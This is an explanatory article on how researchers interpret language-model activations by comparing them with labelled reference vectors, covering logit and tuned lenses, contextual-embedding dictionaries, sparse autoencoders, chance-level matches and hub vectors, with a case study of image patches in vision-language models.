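# Choosing the reference dictionary used to interpret a model's activations

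## Reading an activation by comparing it with labelled vectors

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them step by step into an output. An activation is one of these lists, the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position for one input. In a mid-sized language model, it may hold 4,096 numbers, none of them labelled. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, must therefore get the labels from a source outside the activation.

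A common way to interpret an activation is to take a collection of vectors that already have names, find the ones closest to the activation, and read off their names. Such a collection is called a reference dictionary, and each vector in it is an entry. The entries may come from the model's own vocabulary, words encoded inside sentences, concepts that people picked, or directions that a second network learned. The same activation can get different names from different dictionaries, so a finding such as "the model represents a dog at this point" depends on both the model and what the researcher put into the dictionary.

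### From tokens to vectors and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 items, and the largest version of GPT-2 uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. The model's embedding matrix stores one vector for each vocabulary item, and the model starts by looking up each token's vector. The vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about a river or a loan, so it is called a static token embedding.

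The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the connection between these parts as a residual stream. Each part computes its output from a linear projection of the current vector and adds the result back to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "bank" contains information about the surrounding words, which makes it a contextual embedding.

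The unembedding matrix comes after the last layer and also holds one vector per vocabulary item. The inner product of the final activation and an item's vector is that item's logit, or raw score. The model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Nothing in this design gives the individual numbers a meaning. If the whole residual stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A reader therefore has to interpret an activation by its direction relative to other vectors.

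Elhage and colleagues explain why one should not expect the two vocabulary matrices to be inverses of each other. Without its layers, a model can only guess the next token from the present one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. "Barack" has to lead to "Obama", not back to "Barack". An input embedding represents the present token, while an unembedding vector represents a token that may come next. Some models nevertheless use one matrix for both, including GPT-2, as Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. Elhage and colleagues also found that in large models both sets of vocabulary vectors lie mostly in a small fraction of the available dimensions. Layers can store other information in the remaining dimensions, and few entries in a vocabulary dictionary point in those directions.

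### Score, keep, label

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme that covers most methods that compare an activation with labelled vectors. Here, h is the activation and r_1 to r_N are the labelled vectors.

1. Compute a score s_j = f(h, r_j) for every entry, where f is some measure of similarity.
2. Keep the k entries with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

The number k is small because, as Dar and colleagues remark, nobody can read through a sorted list of 50,000 tokens. But the short list may leave out much of the vector. When they projected vectors onto the vocabulary with the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix, the mathematically natural choice, the top k items did not represent the whole vector well. Projecting with the plain transpose worked reasonably well, at least in GPT-2 medium and similar models.

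What remains open is the choice of entries and the choice of f.

### Four kinds of reference

**Static token embeddings** are the cheapest reference, since the model already contains them. The embedding lens ranks the input embeddings by cosine similarity to the activation. The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix W_U instead:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step. The formula treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer, so it omits every update that the remaining layers would add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the error this can cause. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some vocabulary items over others, and at most layers its average output differed from the model's real average output by 4 to 5 bits. For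 scale, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top item was often just the input token.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer ℓ, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the inner product of A_ℓ h with a vocabulary vector u equals the inner product of h with A_ℓᵀ u, so the tuned lens in effect gives each layer its own dictionary, a transformed copy of the vocabulary vectors. The Jacobian lens also adapts the vocabulary to each layer, but it uses the activation's average effect on the words the model may produce now or later. The tuned lens's labels are still single tokens, and its training favours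 whatever helps to predict the output, which may not be everything the activation represents.

**Contextual embeddings** are activations that the model computed for words in real sentences. To build a dictionary of these for LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues ran almost 3 million short image descriptions through a language model and stored up to 20 vectors per vocabulary item at each of eight layers, giving a pool of about 2.5 million. A match returns a word with its sentence, such as "clocks" from a phrase about a stone tower. The team built the method to read image patches inside language models, and it gave readable labels for them far more often than the two vocabulary lenses did.

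**Concept sets** start with people choosing a list of concepts, such as "striped", "wheel" and "legal language", and collecting labelled examples of each, called the probe dataset. The vector for "striped" might then be the direction that best separates the activations for striped things from all other activations. The dictionary covers only the concepts its makers thought of, and each vector depends on the examples they collected.

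**Learned dictionaries** reverse the order: the vectors come first and the labels afterwards. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the idea behind it is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction, with only a few active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

h ≈ W_dec z + b_dec, with z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

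ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's entries, or latents, and z holds the strength of each one. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus λ times the sum of the strengths, so a larger λ penalises the use of many latents more heavily. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions, and between 80 and 320 active at once. The latents have no names after training, so a person or another language model describes each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

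### A toy example

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how much the reading depends on the comparison measure and the dictionary's entries. Let the activation be h = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dictionary initially contains dog = (2, 0) and car = (0, 1), and we then add tram = (0.7, 0.7).

| Entry | Cosine with h | Inner product with h |
|---|---|---|
| dog = (2, 0) | 0.60 | 1.20 |
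| car = (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| tram = (0.7, 0.7) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With two entries, car is closest to the activation by cosine and dog is closest by inner product. Adding tram to the dictionary, without changing the activation, makes tram the closest by cosine and leaves dog the closest by inner product.

The two measures disagree because the entries' vectors differ in length. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) states that, for the output matrix, a token's logit equals the length of h times the length of the token's vector times the cosine between them. The length of h is the same for every entry, so only the other two factors can affect the ranking. Dog ranks first because its vector is twice as long as car's.

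The right measure depends on the question. If the question is what the model would predict, the score should include length, because the model computes an inner product at its output. Length should be left out if the question is which entry points in the same direction as h. In practice, lengths vary only moderately within a vocabulary, but outliers cause problems. In RoBERTa-large, for example, the standard deviation of input embedding length is about an eighth of the mean (*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, 2025). In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) had to mask glitch tokens, which the model hardly saw in training, because their extreme lengths drew the search toward them regardless of what the neuron did.

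The lenses score each entry independently, so five near-synonyms can fill the top five places and crowd out a second, unrelated component. An SAE approximates the activation as a sum of a few entries, so it can leave out an entry whose contribution is already covered by others. In the same example, with only dog and car available, h is exactly 0.3 dog + 0.8 car, and both words belong in the description. Once tram is available, h is also about 0.86 tram + 0.2 car. The strengths in this second version have a smaller total, so a penalty on strengths favours it, and dog drops out of the description. If only one entry may be active, tram alone accounts for 98% of the squared length of h.

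A real SAE's encoder estimates all the strengths in one pass instead of searching through the combinations, and its estimates may be off. But whether dog appears in the result still depends on which other entries in the dictionary could take its place.

### Why there is always a nearest entry

Any finite list of scores has a highest one, so even an activation made of pure noise has a nearest entry, and that entry's label will look as definite as any other.

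How good would the best match be by luck alone? Suppose the entries point in random directions in d dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) includes a derivation of the basic fact: the cosine between two random vectors has mean 0 and, for large d, follows roughly a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 0.016. The probability that one such cosine exceeds a value t is then, roughly, exp(−d t²/2). With N entries the expected number above t is N times as large, and it falls to one at

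t ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

For d = 4,096, the highest cosine expected by chance is about 0.071 with a vocabulary of 32,000 items and 0.085 with 3 million entries. Making the dictionary almost a hundred times larger raises it by only a fifth, because it depends on N only through the logarithm. The dimension matters more, and with d = 768 the same 32,000 entries give 0.16. These estimates are a little high because they leave out a smaller correcting term. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved the corresponding law for the closest pair among n random vectors. The squared cosine of that pair is about 4 ln n / d, twice the value for a single activation compared with n entries, because n vectors form about n²/2 pairs.

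Activations don't behave like random directions. If they did, a cosine of 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions would be overwhelming evidence of a real match. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of activations from 21 language models, at the layers where the models' languages seemed to share the most. The mean was between 0.86 and 0.99. In such a layer, two activations with a cosine of 0.85 would be less alike than the average random pair.

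This crowding, known as anisotropy, has more than one form. In OPT-6.7B, the mean cosine is 0.99, but it takes 3,477 directions to cover 98% of the variance around the mean. The vectors mostly share one large offset, and subtracting the average activation removes it. Qwen3-8B has the same mean cosine, but two directions cover 98% of the variance, so even after subtracting the average, the vectors differ almost entirely along two axes.

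The dictionary vectors tend to point in similar directions too. In nearly all the models that *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* covers, most pairs of input embeddings have a positive cosine. In RoBERTa-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, the average cosine is 0.32, about ten times the standard deviation expected for random directions. This crowding also helps explain hub vectors, which are entries that are the nearest neighbour of very many activations, whatever those activations represent.

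A milder case shows how far the threshold can move. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines what single layers add to the residual stream of a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. These contributions cluster in about 500 to 800 dimensions, and the cosines between contributions of neighbouring layers on unrelated tokens have a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the theoretical 0.016. If the same spread held for activations and a dictionary of 2.5 million entries, the best match expected by chance would rise from 0.085 to about 0.18. For some of the models that Krojer and colleagues tested, the best matches at layer 16 fall mostly into two groups, around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. Both groups are well above 0.085, but only the higher one is clearly above 0.18. Because the spread was measured on different vectors in a different model, this doesn't establish whether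 the lower group is due to chance. It is a reason to measure the chance level on the activations and dictionary actually in use, for instance by scoring activations from unrelated inputs or by running a random baseline, which repeats the analysis with a random dictionary or an untrained model.

### Resemblance, information and use

When a match exceeds a measured chance level, researchers may take it to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

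The modest claim is that the activation resembles the entry, meaning that the entry's vector is the closest one in the list and closer than expected by chance. The comparison alone can establish this. The result always depends on which vectors are in the list, as the tram example showed.

A stronger claim is that the activation carries the information the label names, so that one could recover it from the activation on new inputs. Resemblance to a labelled vector is a poor guide to whether this is true, because information can lie in directions that barely affect the cosine. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell which of ten languages an activation came from. At the most crowded layers of several models, classifiers using the few directions with nearly all the variance did no better than guessing, while those using the remaining directions, with 2% of the variance, were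 96 to 99% accurate.

Successful prediction also needs a control. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) tested how well properties of concepts could be predicted from the word vectors of BERT, an older language model. One control replaced each concept's properties with the same number of random ones. Predictions from the vectors were clearly better for these random properties than for a table filled entirely with random numbers, although BERT cannot have represented either. The difference came from the structure of the data, and without the control it would have been mistaken for knowledge in the model.

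The strongest claim is that the model uses the information. This does not follow from the other two claims, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, even if no later computation depends on it. Testing the claim requires changing the activation along the relevant direction and measuring the effect on the output. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens. They identified the directions that most affected the lens's reading, removed them from the model's activations, and found that these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. They also required the output to change in a similar way to the lens's reading. For example, if a change makes the lens double the probability of "dog", the model's output should shift similarly. Avrahamy and colleagues applied the same logic to weights. They removed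 one labelled component from a neuron and checked that the neuron stopped responding to the matching inputs but still responded to others. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether their readings affect what the model does.

What an activation resembles, what information it carries and what the model uses can differ even in two dimensions. Suppose the next layer depends only on the first number in h = (0.6, 0.8). The activation resembles tram by cosine similarity. It carries the amounts of dog and car, since both can be read off the two numbers, but the model uses only the amount of dog. Setting the second number to zero would therefore change the nearest entry from tram to dog without changing the model's output.

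## Image patches inside language models, read with three dictionaries

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small square regions called patches and computes a vector for each one. An adapter, or connector, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model then processes the image vectors and the text embeddings as a single sequence.

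Krojer and colleagues built nine such models from existing encoders and language models, which they left unchanged, and trained only a new connector on captioned photographs. An automatic grader gave the models' captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, which had far more extensive training on images. So a language model trained only on text could work with pictures after brief training of a separate component. Krojer and colleagues set out to test the explanation, given in their summary for lay readers, that the connector translates patches into something close to words.

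Training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the words of the caption. Any vector that leads the language model to the right caption will do, whether or not it resembles a word. Earlier studies had compared image vectors with the input embeddings, a natural first choice because the connector inserts its vectors where word embeddings normally enter. Those studies found few sensible matches, but they relied on examples from one or two models. Their results left open whether the image vectors were unlike words or the input embeddings were the wrong dictionary.

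### Building a dictionary from captions

LatentLens replaces the vocabulary with the dictionary of words in context described above. Its almost 3 million image descriptions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", come from the Visual Genome collection and contain 26,862 different vocabulary items. The dictionary stores vectors from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24, and from two layers near the end of the language model.

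To read a patch, the team takes its activation at any layer, computes the cosine with every stored vector, and keeps the five closest entries. The search covers all eight layers at once, so a patch at layer 0 can match a word at layer 16. If an entry belongs to a piece of a word, the team completes the word from its sentence, so "elf" becomes "belfry".

The language models process text from left to right, so the vector at a word reflects the words before it but not those after it. The entry for "clocks" therefore contains some information about the stone tower mentioned earlier in its phrase. To measure how much this context adds, Krojer and colleagues compared the phrase with the bare word in 50 successful matches. The phrase described the patch better in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%.

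The sentences in the dictionary also affect which word matches a patch best. For 20 patches, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the best-matching phrases over six rounds, keeping the variants with the highest cosine each time. The cosine rose for 17 patches, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.017. For seven patches, the closest word changed. One went from "beef", in a phrase about a sign, to "meats". The general meaning tends to survive such changes, but about a third of the top words depended on which captions were in the collection.

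### Results on fifteen models

The team's nine models combine three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). DINOv2 is of particular interest because its developers trained it on images without any text. Krojer and colleagues also included six finished models from other developers, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The team drew 100 patches for every combination of layer and lens in each of the nine models. It gave GPT-5 the picture with the patch outlined in red, a close-up of the patch, and the five words the lens had returned. GPT-5 could mark a word as concrete (visible in the patch), abstract (related to it) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 marked at least one word. To check these judgments, the team labelled 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them.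 Agreement by chance would have been about 51%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of patches interpretable, the embedding lens 32% and the logit lens 24%. With the embedding lens, the OLMo models scored 34 to 62% from the input onward, while the Qwen2 models stayed below 20%. The logit lens scored below 25% in the early layers of every model the team built, then reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. LatentLens stayed between about 53% and 85% in all nine models. Patches from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, were as interpretable as the others, so the resemblance to words does not depend on the encoder having learned from text.

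A trained correction did not rescue the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to about 1.15 million image vectors for four of the pairings, with these average percentages of interpretable patches:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

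The last row is puzzling. The tuned lens helped in OLMo's early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind the logit lens from layer 24 on, where it should have had little left to correct. The lens may have been trained badly. Or the model's final output at a patch may be less readable than the layers shortly before it, and a lens that imitates that output would be less readable too. The loss starts with the caption, so these models were never trained to predict anything sensible at a patch.

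The size of the dictionary mattered much less than its kind. For three pairings, the team drew random samples from the stored vectors and repeated the test:

| Share of the stored vectors | Interpretable patches |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

The smallest sample holds only about 2,500 entries, far fewer than any of the vocabularies, and still gives a success rate of 58%. Krojer and colleagues take this to mean that a small dictionary is enough to find the right area of meaning, and a larger one makes the description more precise. But the test could also be easy to pass, since the success rate hardly depends on which 2,500 words the dictionary contains.

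### Early patches and middle-layer words

Because the search runs across layers, it also shows which layer's word representations a patch most resembles. Patches at the input matched words from the middle layers, although one would expect them to match words from the earliest. In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the closest entries for layer-0 patches came from layer 8, and in Qwen2 with SigLIP the closest entries came from layer 16 whatever the depth of the patch. The team calls this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in the six finished models too. Their explanation is that the encoder and connector have already done the work that a language model's first layers do for text, so a patch enters the model in a state that a word reaches only after those layers.

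This would explain why static embeddings are a poor reference for patches even at the input. But the same analysis is a reason to be cautious about the phrase "across all layers". In the models with frozen language models, the cosine between a patch's vector and its starting vector often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text it often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. One likely cause is that image vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, so the updates that each layer adds barely change their direction. If a patch's vector hardly changes between layers 0 and 16, then its good scores at layers 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are largely repeated measurements of the same result.

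### How easily a patch can pass

The judge accepted a patch if any one of five words fitted, and its instructions defined a fit broadly. The abstract category included "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The most frequent abstract words were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which suit nearly any photograph.

Such leniency adds up quickly. If a random caption word has probability p of fitting, the probability that at least one of five independent words fits is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 23% for p = 5% and 41% for p = 10%. A random baseline would measure how often words pass by chance, for instance by giving the judge the words that LatentLens found for a patch in a different picture. Krojer and colleagues ran no such test, but two of their other experiments give a rough idea of this rate.

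In one experiment, the team tracked a connector through training. After 100 steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing, the judge accepted 11.7% of patches, which the team describes as near-random. After 1,000 steps, it accepted 67% in the first two layers and 17% in the deeper ones. These rates show that the judge does not automatically accept caption words.

The other experiment replaced captioning with the narrower task of answering "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. This model's patches shared no neighbours with the captioning model's. The judge still accepted 38%, because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these words may reflect real information, since the task was about position. But 38% is more than the embedding lens or the logit lens scored on average with properly trained models.

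The 68% score should be compared with chance rather than zero. It is probably well above chance, but how far above is uncertain. The global category is less of a concern than it first appears, because it makes up about 16% of LatentLens's accepted words, while two-thirds are concrete. A stricter rule would therefore lower the score without eliminating the lead.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that LatentLens changes two things at once, because its entries are contextual and also come from descriptions of images. Those descriptions mention things like cows, windows and colours, so even a bad match has a fair chance of naming something in the picture. A bad match from a vocabulary may instead be a word ending, a foreign word or a fragment of program code. The paper's randomly chosen examples include "UnitOfWork" and ".DropDownL.." among the vocabulary lenses' outputs.

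One could separate the two effects by restricting the embedding lens to the 26,862 vocabulary items that occur in the captions, or by building LatentLens from text unrelated to images. Krojer and colleagues have released a more general pool of vectors, but the published percentages come from Visual Genome. They acknowledge that Visual Genome may also explain the large share of nouns, 45 to 50% of all matches, and that pictures from specialised sciences or non-Western settings may get poorer descriptions.

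### Resembling a word and predicting the next one

When a picture contains printed text, LatentLens and the logit lens give different answers. On a patch with the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" for OLMo with CLIP, while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations ("couches" and "couch potato"). The judge scored only whether a word described the patch, so it could not give credit for continuations.

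The logit lens's 24% is thus a poor score on a test of description, and it doesn't measure how well the lens recovers the model's predictions. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish between the vocabulary matrices. If the unembedding matrix yields a sensible word at some layer, the meaning may have been in the patch from the start, or the language model may have added it by that layer. The paper therefore uses the embedding lens.

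A vocabulary can describe patches in early layers if the unembedding matrix is combined with one added transformation, as Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They placed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and looked for the attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention component) whose output most strongly promoted the right word. Disabling the top 10% of heads destroyed the ability to transcribe, while disabling the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage. These heads also work on more than text. When the researchers redirected them to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers".

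Feucht and colleagues then added up the matrices with which these heads turn an input into an output. The sum is a single matrix L, and their verbalization lens is

VerbalLens(h) = LogitLens(L h)

Like the tuned lens, this in effect compares h with a transformed copy of the vocabulary. The difference lies in where the transformation comes from. The tuned lens learns to imitate the output at the patch itself, which nobody trained to mean anything. The matrix L comes from the parts of the model that fetch information from patches when it is needed for an answer. (The Jacobian lens transforms the vocabulary in yet another way.)

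With L in place, the vocabulary gave sensible words from layer 0 in all four models. The team also used photographs with known contents, so the evidence does not rest only on a lenient judge. They compared the highest probability of a word such as "backpack" in pictures with and without the object. The verbalization lens separated the two groups almost perfectly at every layer. It was much worse at locating the object. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.161 for the plain logit lens and 0.167 for a matrix built from random heads.

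On the LatentLens test, the verbalization lens did about as well as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points better on the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. LatentLens was already known to be weak on that model, and an explanation emerged two months later.

### Hub vectors and the November 2026 correction

Among the six finished models, the two from the Molmo family had done very well, averaging 86% and 78%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B had reached only 33 to 35%, and Qwen2-VL-7B had dropped sharply at some layers. Krojer and colleagues had left the question of why larger models gave less consistent results to future work. A reader could easily have concluded that some models, especially large ones, stop representing images in a word-like way.

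In November 2026 the team added a correction to the paper. On these three models, a few contextual embeddings were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the pictures contained. When the researchers standardised every dimension of the vectors and scored the same pictures with the same judge, the drops disappeared and the scores stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers. The low scores had come from the comparison, and the three models represented the images in much the same way as the others.

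These entries were hub vectors. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies hubs through k-occurrences, the number of times a point appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points. A hundred patches with five neighbours each fill 500 places, which fixes the average count over 2.5 million entries. If those places were spread evenly, hardly any entry would appear twice, but a hub appears in many of the lists. Their earlier *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data* (2009) had shown that the counts become more uneven as the number of dimensions grows. Criteo AI Lab's summary of the research, *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data*, adds that for hubs to form, the data must also have some centre, since points near it are close to all the other points.

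Crowded activations supply such a centre. Write every patch vector as h = m + δ, where m is the average patch and δ is what distinguishes this one. Its inner product with an entry r is then

h · r = m · r + δ · r

For a given entry, the first term is the same for every patch. If it varies more from entry to entry than the second term does, the entries that best match the average patch rank highest for every patch, and the picture's content affects only the order of the lower-ranked entries.

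A two-dimensional example reproduces the effect. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the patch vector (10, 1) and one of a car gives (10, −1). The first number is the shared offset and the second represents the content. The dictionary contains background = (4, 0), dog = (1, 2) and car = (1, −2).

| Entry | Dog photo, before | Car photo, before | Dog photo, after | Car photo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
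| background | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| car | 0.36 | 0.53 | −0.89 | 0.89 |

The numbers are cosines, and "after" means after subtracting the average patch (10, 0) from the patches and the average entry (2, 0) from the entries. Before the subtraction, "background" is the nearest entry for both photographs, with a cosine so high that the match looks nearly certain. After it, the nearest entry is a different word for each photograph.

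A few oversized dimensions can have the same effect. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions and find that they dominate measures of similarity between activations. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, these dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in a text. Through most layers, any two tokens in first position have a mean cosine above 0.99, whatever the words are. Elsewhere in the text the means are 0.62 and 0.56, which is still high. A single dimension can outweigh thousands of others. If two vectors with 4,096 dimensions both have the value 100 in one dimension and unrelated values around 1 or −1 in the rest, their cosine is about 10,000 / 14,095, or 0.71.

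Standardising deals with both problems. For each dimension i, one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

h′ᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Krojer and colleagues did this separately for the patches and the text vectors, using statistics computed for each from inputs outside the test. Subtraction removes the shared offset, and division keeps any single dimension from dominating the result. Because the correction does both, its success doesn't show whether the problem was caused by a shared offset or by dominant "rogue" dimensions. The team had looked for rogue dimensions in their original analysis and found no systematic sign of them, so a shared offset is the more likely cause.

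The correction also makes some of the other results less certain. The team applied it only to the three models with the deepest drops, so the 68% average appears to use uncorrected scores. The 32% for the embedding lens may also be too low, because the update reports standardised scores only for LatentLens. In their account of how the project developed, Krojer and colleagues mention that uninterpretable patches often shared the same nearest input embeddings, as they would if hubs were present. Hubs probably also explain part of the 40.5-point lead that Feucht and colleagues found on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, since they compared their method with the original LatentLens. Where one layer supplies the closest words at every depth, as layer 16 does in Qwen2 with SigLIP, hubs in that layer are a possible explanation alongside the Mid-Layer Leap.

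Hubs can also raise a score. When Feucht and colleagues rebuilt LatentLens, they found that some of the closest entries were blank spaces, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, so they searched 32 neighbours and kept the first five with text. Blanks are easy to notice, but a hub labelled "background" would appear just as indiscriminately, and the judge would accept it for many images. Counting the different entries that appear across a set of unrelated images would reveal both kinds of hub without a judge.

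### Using contextual embeddings to check an answer

A year before LatentLens, *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) compared patches with contextual embeddings to detect hallucinations, which are answers that the picture does not support. Its method, ContextualLens, needs no large collection of text, because its only dictionary entry is the model's own answer. It averages the activations at the answer's tokens at one layer and computes the cosine similarity between this average and each patch, possibly at another layer. The highest similarity is the confidence score. A low score means that no patch closely resembles the answer, so the model may have made it up.

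The benefit of context is clearest with attributes. Suppose a person in a picture wears a green jacket and the model wrongly says that their hair is green. A check using the logit lens accepts the answer because it detects "green" in the picture. In ContextualLens, the vector for "green" comes from an answer to a question about hair, so it matches the jacket poorly. LatentLens takes its vectors from text that the model processed without any image, whereas the answer's tokens in ContextualLens follow the image and the question, so their activations can already contain information from both.

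Phukan and colleagues did include a random baseline, and the results would be hard to interpret without it. These are scores for Qwen2-VL-7B on 250 test questions per category, measured by average precision, where 1 is perfect:

| Category | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
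| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens has an average precision of 0.830 on attributes, only slightly above the 0.812 that random scores give. The random baseline is high because it is about equal to the share of positive cases, and most of the cases here are positive. The logit lens is also close to guessing on comparisons and spatial relations.

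ContextualLens improves on it in every row, but does less well against the output probability, which measures how confident the model was in its answer and involves no dictionary. The output probability is clearly better on counting, and on the second model, InternLM-XComposer2, it is also better on text in the image, by 0.856 to 0.772. ContextualLens fails on counting because no patch resembles the number two. In one example the right answer, "3", scored 0.891 and the wrong answer, "2", scored 0.892, with much the same patches highlighted.

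The choice of layers could also have inflated the method's scores. Phukan and colleagues picked the best pair of layers for each category using 250 separate questions. When they instead chose each category's layers using the other categories, InternLM's scores barely changed except on text in the image, where the score fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

For simple objects, the logit lens can still be good enough. *Same Attention, Different Truths* reports that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in a model's middle and late layers, but that the logit lens finds the object's name in the attended regions only when the object is real. A single static entry is enough for this task because it only requires checking whether the object is present.

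### From readable patches to patches the model uses

Krojer and colleagues' results suggest that a language model does not necessarily make use of the patches that are readable. LLaMA3 with DINOv2 had more interpretable patches than LLaMA3 with SigLIP, 77% against 62%, but its captions were much worse, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 7.0. The team also tried removing 30% of the patches, either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers judged the results too preliminary to publish.

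Kaduri and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses its image patches, without assigning words to any patch. They blocked attention to the image in InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, and measured how many objects from the original description still appeared. Blocking it from layer 40 onward made hardly any difference. A lens might well find good words for the patches' activations at layer 60, but by then the model already has the information it needs from them. When the researchers blocked the tokens of the request "describe the image" from attending to the patches at every layer, the description lost every object, even though the answer's tokens could still attend to the image.

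Feucht and colleagues come closest to connecting a label with an effect. They obtained a direction for a concept by applying a truncated inverse of their transformation L, which they truncated to keep noise out. Then they removed one concept's direction from the patches and added another's in proportion. When they replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod on a green plant stem, with a glossy reddish-brown finish evidently carried over from the ant. When they replaced "tractor" with "revolver" in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model described a revolver and explained the remaining wheels and licence plate by calling the picture surreal.

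Across 256 photographs, these edits worked better than edits with the plain unembedding vectors. Researchers usually had to add the new concept several times more strongly than they removed the old one, so the removed direction probably did not contain all of the model's information about the object. The experiment supports the verbalization lens's directions. LatentLens would need its own test, in which researchers push a patch toward a different caption word and check whether the model's description changes to match. Krojer expects it often would, but the team has not yet run this test.

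## Do multilingual models think in English?

When the entries in a reference dictionary are words, each label has a language as well as a meaning. An activation that represented a flower in no particular language would still be labeled with an English, French or Chinese word. So if a lens returns English words while a model works on a French text, the English may come from the model or from the dictionary.

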